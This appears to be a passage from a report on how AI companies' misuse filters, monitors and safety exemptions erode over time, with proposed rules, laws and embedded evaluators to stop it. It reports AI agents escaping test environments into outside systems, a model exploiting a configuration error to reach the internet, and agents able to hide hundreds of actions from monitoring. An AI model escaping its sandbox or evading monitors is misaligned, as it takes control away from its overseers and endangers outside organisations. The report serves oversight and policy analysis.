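| Cases per reviewer | Reviewers with too little time to look carefully | The load falls because the company exempts work from review |
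| Time from alert to action | Warnings that nobody handles in time | Staff close alerts without investigating them |
| Monitoring coverage | Work that bypasses the control | The company leaves a whole platform out of the total |

### What AI companies have published

Anthropic has published some figures of this kind. One is the share of Claude Code users with an always-allow rule for shell commands, which measures how common exemptions are but not how old they are. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* covers monitoring figures the company released in September 2026. About 30,000 AI agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform. An online monitor checked every action before it ran, and a second system reviewed their work afterwards.

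In August, the online monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. The second system flagged one or two in every 1,000 transcripts, and human reviewers received about 50 high-priority cases a week. So Anthropic has published coverage for that platform and part of the reviewers' workload, but outsiders can't work out how much time each case gets without knowing how many reviewers share those 50 cases.

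The block rate, like the approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, means little unless the company also tests the monitor on known dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on evaluations of the second system, which is the kind of evidence needed to interpret these counts.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. This number could rise because more people misused the models, because Anthropic got better at catching them, or because it made its rules stricter. Like TSA's count of confiscated guns, it doesn't show how many cases the company missed.

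Anthropic describes its coverage outside the main platform less precisely. It said in August that it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of internal work by its most advanced agents. A percentage and a list of what the monitoring still leaves out would be more useful. The contractor platforms that ran without biological weapons filters for eleven months show how much a single omission can matter.

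An incident in April 2026 shows why response time can be misleading. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, workers at a data-labelling contractor exploited a flaw to get access to Mythos Preview, a model that was not open to the public. Anthropic dealt with this within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks, including two in which it covered Mythos Preview, and the warning came from outside the company. A company should therefore report how long a problem existed before the alert, as well as the time from alert to action.

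Some of these figures could help an attacker, for example by showing which systems nobody monitors. Carlucci and colleagues therefore recommend publishing only totals or redacted figures and giving the full data in confidence to an auditor, such as a government AI safety institute. They note that current AI regulation doesn't generally require companies to disclose such operational data.

Outside reviewers have had some confidential access, but much less than this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR expects different terms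 for future reviews. An auditor who could plant test cases and see the raw results would depend much less on the company's account.

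## Which rules keep a safety control from being loosened step by step?

A company can know its filter's miss rate exactly and still loosen the filter, because knowing the rate doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. Engineers and accident investigators have proposed rules about who may loosen a control, what proof they need, and what happens when the control fails too often. These rules take little effort to write, but people can easily get around them if the wrong person can grant exceptions.

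### Taking the threshold away from people in a hurry

The team that hears the complaints about a filter often sets its threshold too. An obvious remedy is to let someone whose career doesn't depend on throughput set the threshold. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended this to NASA after the second loss of a space shuttle. Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board wanted an independent Technical Engineering Authority to own the technical requirements and all waivers to them, so that shuttle managers could no longer exempt their own programme from a rule.

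The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted a permanent office because it had seen vigilance fade. After Challenger, the presidential commission had criticised a "silent safety" system that lacked enough money, staff or authority. Seventeen years later, the board expected to find a much stronger programme but found the remains of a once robust one.

By March 2004, NASA had set up an Engineering and Safety Center to do independent testing and review. This gave reviewers information from outside the project teams, but reviewers who can only advise can't refuse a waiver. NASA also gave its chief engineer authority over technical requirements, and later spread that authority among engineers at its field centres who are outside the chain of command of the programmes they check.

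In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety opposed the next shuttle launch because of the danger from falling foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and they did not appeal because the crew could have sheltered on the space station. The shuttle returned safely, though that doesn't prove Griffin was right. The two officials' independence did not stop the launch, but Griffin knew about their objections when he decided. Before the Challenger launch, engineers' objections had not reached the senior officials who approved it.

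Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI companies give safety staff the power to delay a release, and that managers who are under pressure to ship not be able to overrule them. They also want companies to record safety objections formally and answer them in writing.

A separate owner who hears about every miss but few false positives will tend to set the threshold too strictly, for the same reason that a product team sets it too loosely. The owner therefore needs to see both error rates, even if only the product team has to answer for delays.

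### Making it harder to loosen than to tighten

A filter that is too loose can go unnoticed for much longer than one that is too strict, so it makes sense to let people tighten a control on reasonable suspicion but require measured evidence before they loosen it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA to adjust its standards "only under the most rigorous, safety-driven process".

Taken too far, a rule that sets a heavier burden of proof for loosening a control than for tightening it would discourage precautions like Fable 5's strict launch filter, which Anthropic expected to relax soon. A company could let emergency restrictions lapse after, say, 30 days unless somebody justifies keeping them, and apply the heavier burden only to changes that loosen a control beyond its pre-emergency setting.

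The evidence must also use a fixed baseline, or small losses can add up, as they do in bio-creep. If a company lets a change raise the miss rate by up to 4 percentage points, it should measure that increase from the original setting, not the most recent one.

But the original setting may have been wrong. If Anthropic had treated the miss rate of Fable 5's launch filter as a permanent limit, it could rarely have relaxed the filter. A better rule would be to decide at launch how many misses are acceptable, write that limit down, and hold later versions to it. People can still change the limit, but they should do so openly and as a separate decision.

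### Exemptions that expire

To end a permanent exemption, someone has to remember it exists and take it away from a person who likes having it. If the exemption has an end date, the holder has to get it renewed to keep it. For this reason, computer security teams often grant administrator access for only a few hours.

Expiry dates do little to limit exemptions if renewal is automatic. Suppose a company grants ten exemptions a month. If none ends, 360 will be in force after three years. If each lasts three months and holders renew half of them each time, an exemption lasts six months on average and the total settles at about 60. If holders renew nine in ten, the average rises to 30 months and the total climbs towards 300.

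Each NASA waiver of the launch constraint on the booster seals covered only one flight, but Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, issued six in a row. An expiry date works much better if someone other than the person who issued the waiver has to approve the renewal, and if each renewal requires stronger evidence than the last.

Expiry dates can also expose mistakes. If the setting that switched off the filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms had expired after three months, the filters would have come on, or someone would have had to ask why they were off.

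### A budget for failures

Google's reliability engineers popularised a rule called the error budget. A team decides how much failure it will tolerate, for example by promising that a service will work 99.9 per cent of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime over 30 days. While some of that budget remains, developers can release new features as fast as they like. Once it is used up, they release only repairs until the service is reliable again.

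The budget rule settles in advance the dispute between developers, who want to release quickly, and operators, who want stability. Without a budget, the more senior or more stubborn side tends to win. Support for the rule comes mostly from engineers' experience. It suits outages because everybody notices them, but a misuse filter's failures mostly go unnoticed, so a budget based on known incidents would almost never run out.

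A company could base the budget on seeded tests instead. For example, it could plant 400 harmful cases a quarter and stop all loosening if the filter misses more than 40. With a true miss rate of exactly 10 per cent, the filter would exceed the budget in about 46 per cent of quarters. To reduce the chance of exceeding it to 5 per cent, the team would have to keep the true rate at about 7.8 per cent. Because running close to the limit means frequent halts, the team has its own reason to keep a margin.

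Rasmussen observed that people use up safety improvements, and a team with 15 allowed misses left near the end of a quarter may likewise see them as permission to loosen the filter. For harms such as a biological attack, no company could reasonably allow a set number of real failures, so only planted cases and harmless near misses should count toward the limit.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic halted some work in 2026, but each decided when to stop only after something had gone wrong, not under a budget fixed beforehand. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic found that its models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. Its August post on improving alignment and security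 describes halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved training into offline environments and used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the attacks exposed previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed before training resumed on 1 October.

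The September incident was much smaller than the one in July, but it led OpenAI to stop training. This suggests that OpenAI had become more willing to halt, which is good evidence that companies tighten controls after serious incidents.

The pauses are weaker evidence that companies will act before something goes wrong, since each one followed a case of models getting somewhere they should not have been. OpenAI also decided for itself when training could safely restart. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

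### What the law requires

By late November 2026, governments relied mainly on AI companies to disclose their own practices. The table summarises the main rules for large developers. The entries for American states are based on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Rule | Start | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days | No routine audit |
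| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforcement powers scheduled for August 2026 | Document models; assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable | The European Commission can demand information and evaluate models |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | Voluntary pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators | Companies choose the evaluators |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework and model reports, report critical incidents within 72 hours | A state office oversees developers |
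| Illinois' SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to California's | Independent compliance audits |

The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the law requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, currently every quarter. The summaries matter because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, before any public release. New York will also have a university centre that evaluates advanced AI and helps the state review the frameworks.

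The penalties are small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its duties on large developers apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum first fine is less than 0.2 per cent of revenue. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

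A compliance audit may not detect gradual loosening, because a company that weakens its framework and then follows the weaker version can pass every year. To find the change, the auditor would have to compare this year's framework with the original. California's law helps a little, because a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But giving a reason for a change is much easier than showing that protection hasn't fallen.

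Governments can also sue after the damage. In November, California accused OpenAI of violating consumer protection law and creating a public nuisance, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The state wants a court to order the company to test its models safely. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state still has to prove these claims. If the case goes far enough, it might make public the internal records of exceptions and warnings that researchers would need to tell whether the company's controls had been getting weaker.

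### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company but for somebody else. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place a model runs. An outsider with access only to the finished model can't check those procedures.

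Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and much the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. It also reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and that METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

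Ten days before these terms, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports. The companies' worry about trade secrets is reasonable, but readers may need details of how a model works to judge its risk.

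OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment evaluations, starting in early December, and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff, can request redactions, and bars Transluce from publishing results about models used only internally. Transluce accepts no payment and will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, a body above the company's managers.

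Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project at OpenAI, involving six people over four months. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access.

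Another doubt concerns who pays the evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators to have funding that doesn't come from the developer and access that doesn't depend on its cooperation. None of the voluntary arrangements provides both.

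The evaluators may also be studying the wrong things to catch a loosened misuse filter. At OpenAI, they are mainly studying whether models work against their developers and whether monitors would notice. At Anthropic, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report, which is much more relevant. But CNA reports that SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, where evaluators have a narrow task and need the company's approval to publish.

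### When people switch off a strict control

The main objection to all these rules is that they can keep a control so strict that people stop using it. Households unplug smoke alarms that go off whenever they cook, and programmers turn off permission prompts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised NASA managers for deferring to "layered and cumbersome regulations" at the expense of the fundamentals of safety, so more rules would not necessarily have helped them.

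Suppose a company's strict control catches 95 per cent of the harmful cases it checks, but people route 30 per cent of their work around it. If the bypassed work is as dangerous as the rest, the control catches only about 67 per cent of all harmful cases. A looser control that catches 85 per cent of the harmful cases it checks, and that people bypass only 5 per cent of the time, catches about 81 per cent of all harmful cases, so loosening the control would make the company safer.

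This is a good argument against freezing a threshold, but not against a fixed limit on misses. If every harmful case that bypasses the control counts as a miss, the strict setting misses 33 per cent and the looser one 19 per cent, so a request to loosen it should succeed. The people asking for the change would have to measure the bypassing, though, not just say that users are annoyed. They should also check whether the company could close the bypass, since the strict control would then catch 95 per cent.

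The objection is also weaker where users can't switch off the control, as with the filter on Fable 5. Anthropic loses business if a customer takes a blocked question to another company's model, but an attacker benefits only if that model is capable enough. Tightening can still fail for lack of capacity, as with the airport queues of 2016, so the owner of a threshold also needs the power to ask for more staff.

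### One request, from proposal to decision

In an invented example of the rules working together, harmless scores centre on 0 and harmful ones on 3, as before. A company launches a misuse filter with a threshold of 1.5 and promises that the filter will never miss more than 10 per cent of harmful requests, counting exempted ones. It later raises the threshold to 1.7, but customers still complain, so the product team asks for 1.9.

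| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5, at launch | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 1.7, now | 4.5% | 9.7% |
| 1.9, requested | 2.9% | 13.6% |

The team points out that the change would add only about 4 percentage points to the miss rate, not much more than the last change did. But the decision belongs to a safety owner whose boss doesn't judge her on complaints, and she compares the request with the launch setting. The miss rate would be double what it was at launch and over the limit.

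She checks the prediction by testing the new threshold on 300 fresh harmful requests. Because the team wants to loosen the filter, it must show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 10 per cent, which allows at most 21 misses. The filter misses 41, so she refuses the change.

If the filter receives a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones each quarter, her refusal to loosen the threshold means that it blocks about 16,000 more harmless requests and about four more harmful ones. This is worthwhile only if missing a harmful request is more than about 4,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, and the company thinks it is 10,000 times as bad.

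She also finds that many of the complaints come from one research hospital, so she checks its staff and lets them use the 1.9 threshold for 90 days. If the hospital sends 1 per cent of all harmful requests, the exception raises the total miss rate by 0.04 percentage points, which keeps it just under the limit.

Meanwhile, the team retrains the filter, and the scores of harmful requests now centre on 3.4. With a threshold of 1.9, it misses 6.7 per cent of them, the same as at launch, and blocks only 2.9 per cent of harmless requests. A test on 300 cases would wrongly reject a filter this good about 36 per cent of the time. The team therefore tests it on 1,000 fresh cases and allows up to 84 misses, which reduces that risk to about 2 per cent. The filter misses 70, and the owner approves it. The hospital's exemption expires, and nobody asks to renew it.

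The company then plants 400 harmful cases every quarter to test the retrained filter, and allows at most 40 misses. The filter should exceed that limit only about once in 200 quarters. If the owner had approved the original request, the filter would have exceeded it in about 98 per cent of quarters. An outside auditor sees both the rejected and the approved request, and repeats the test with harmful cases that the company has never seen.
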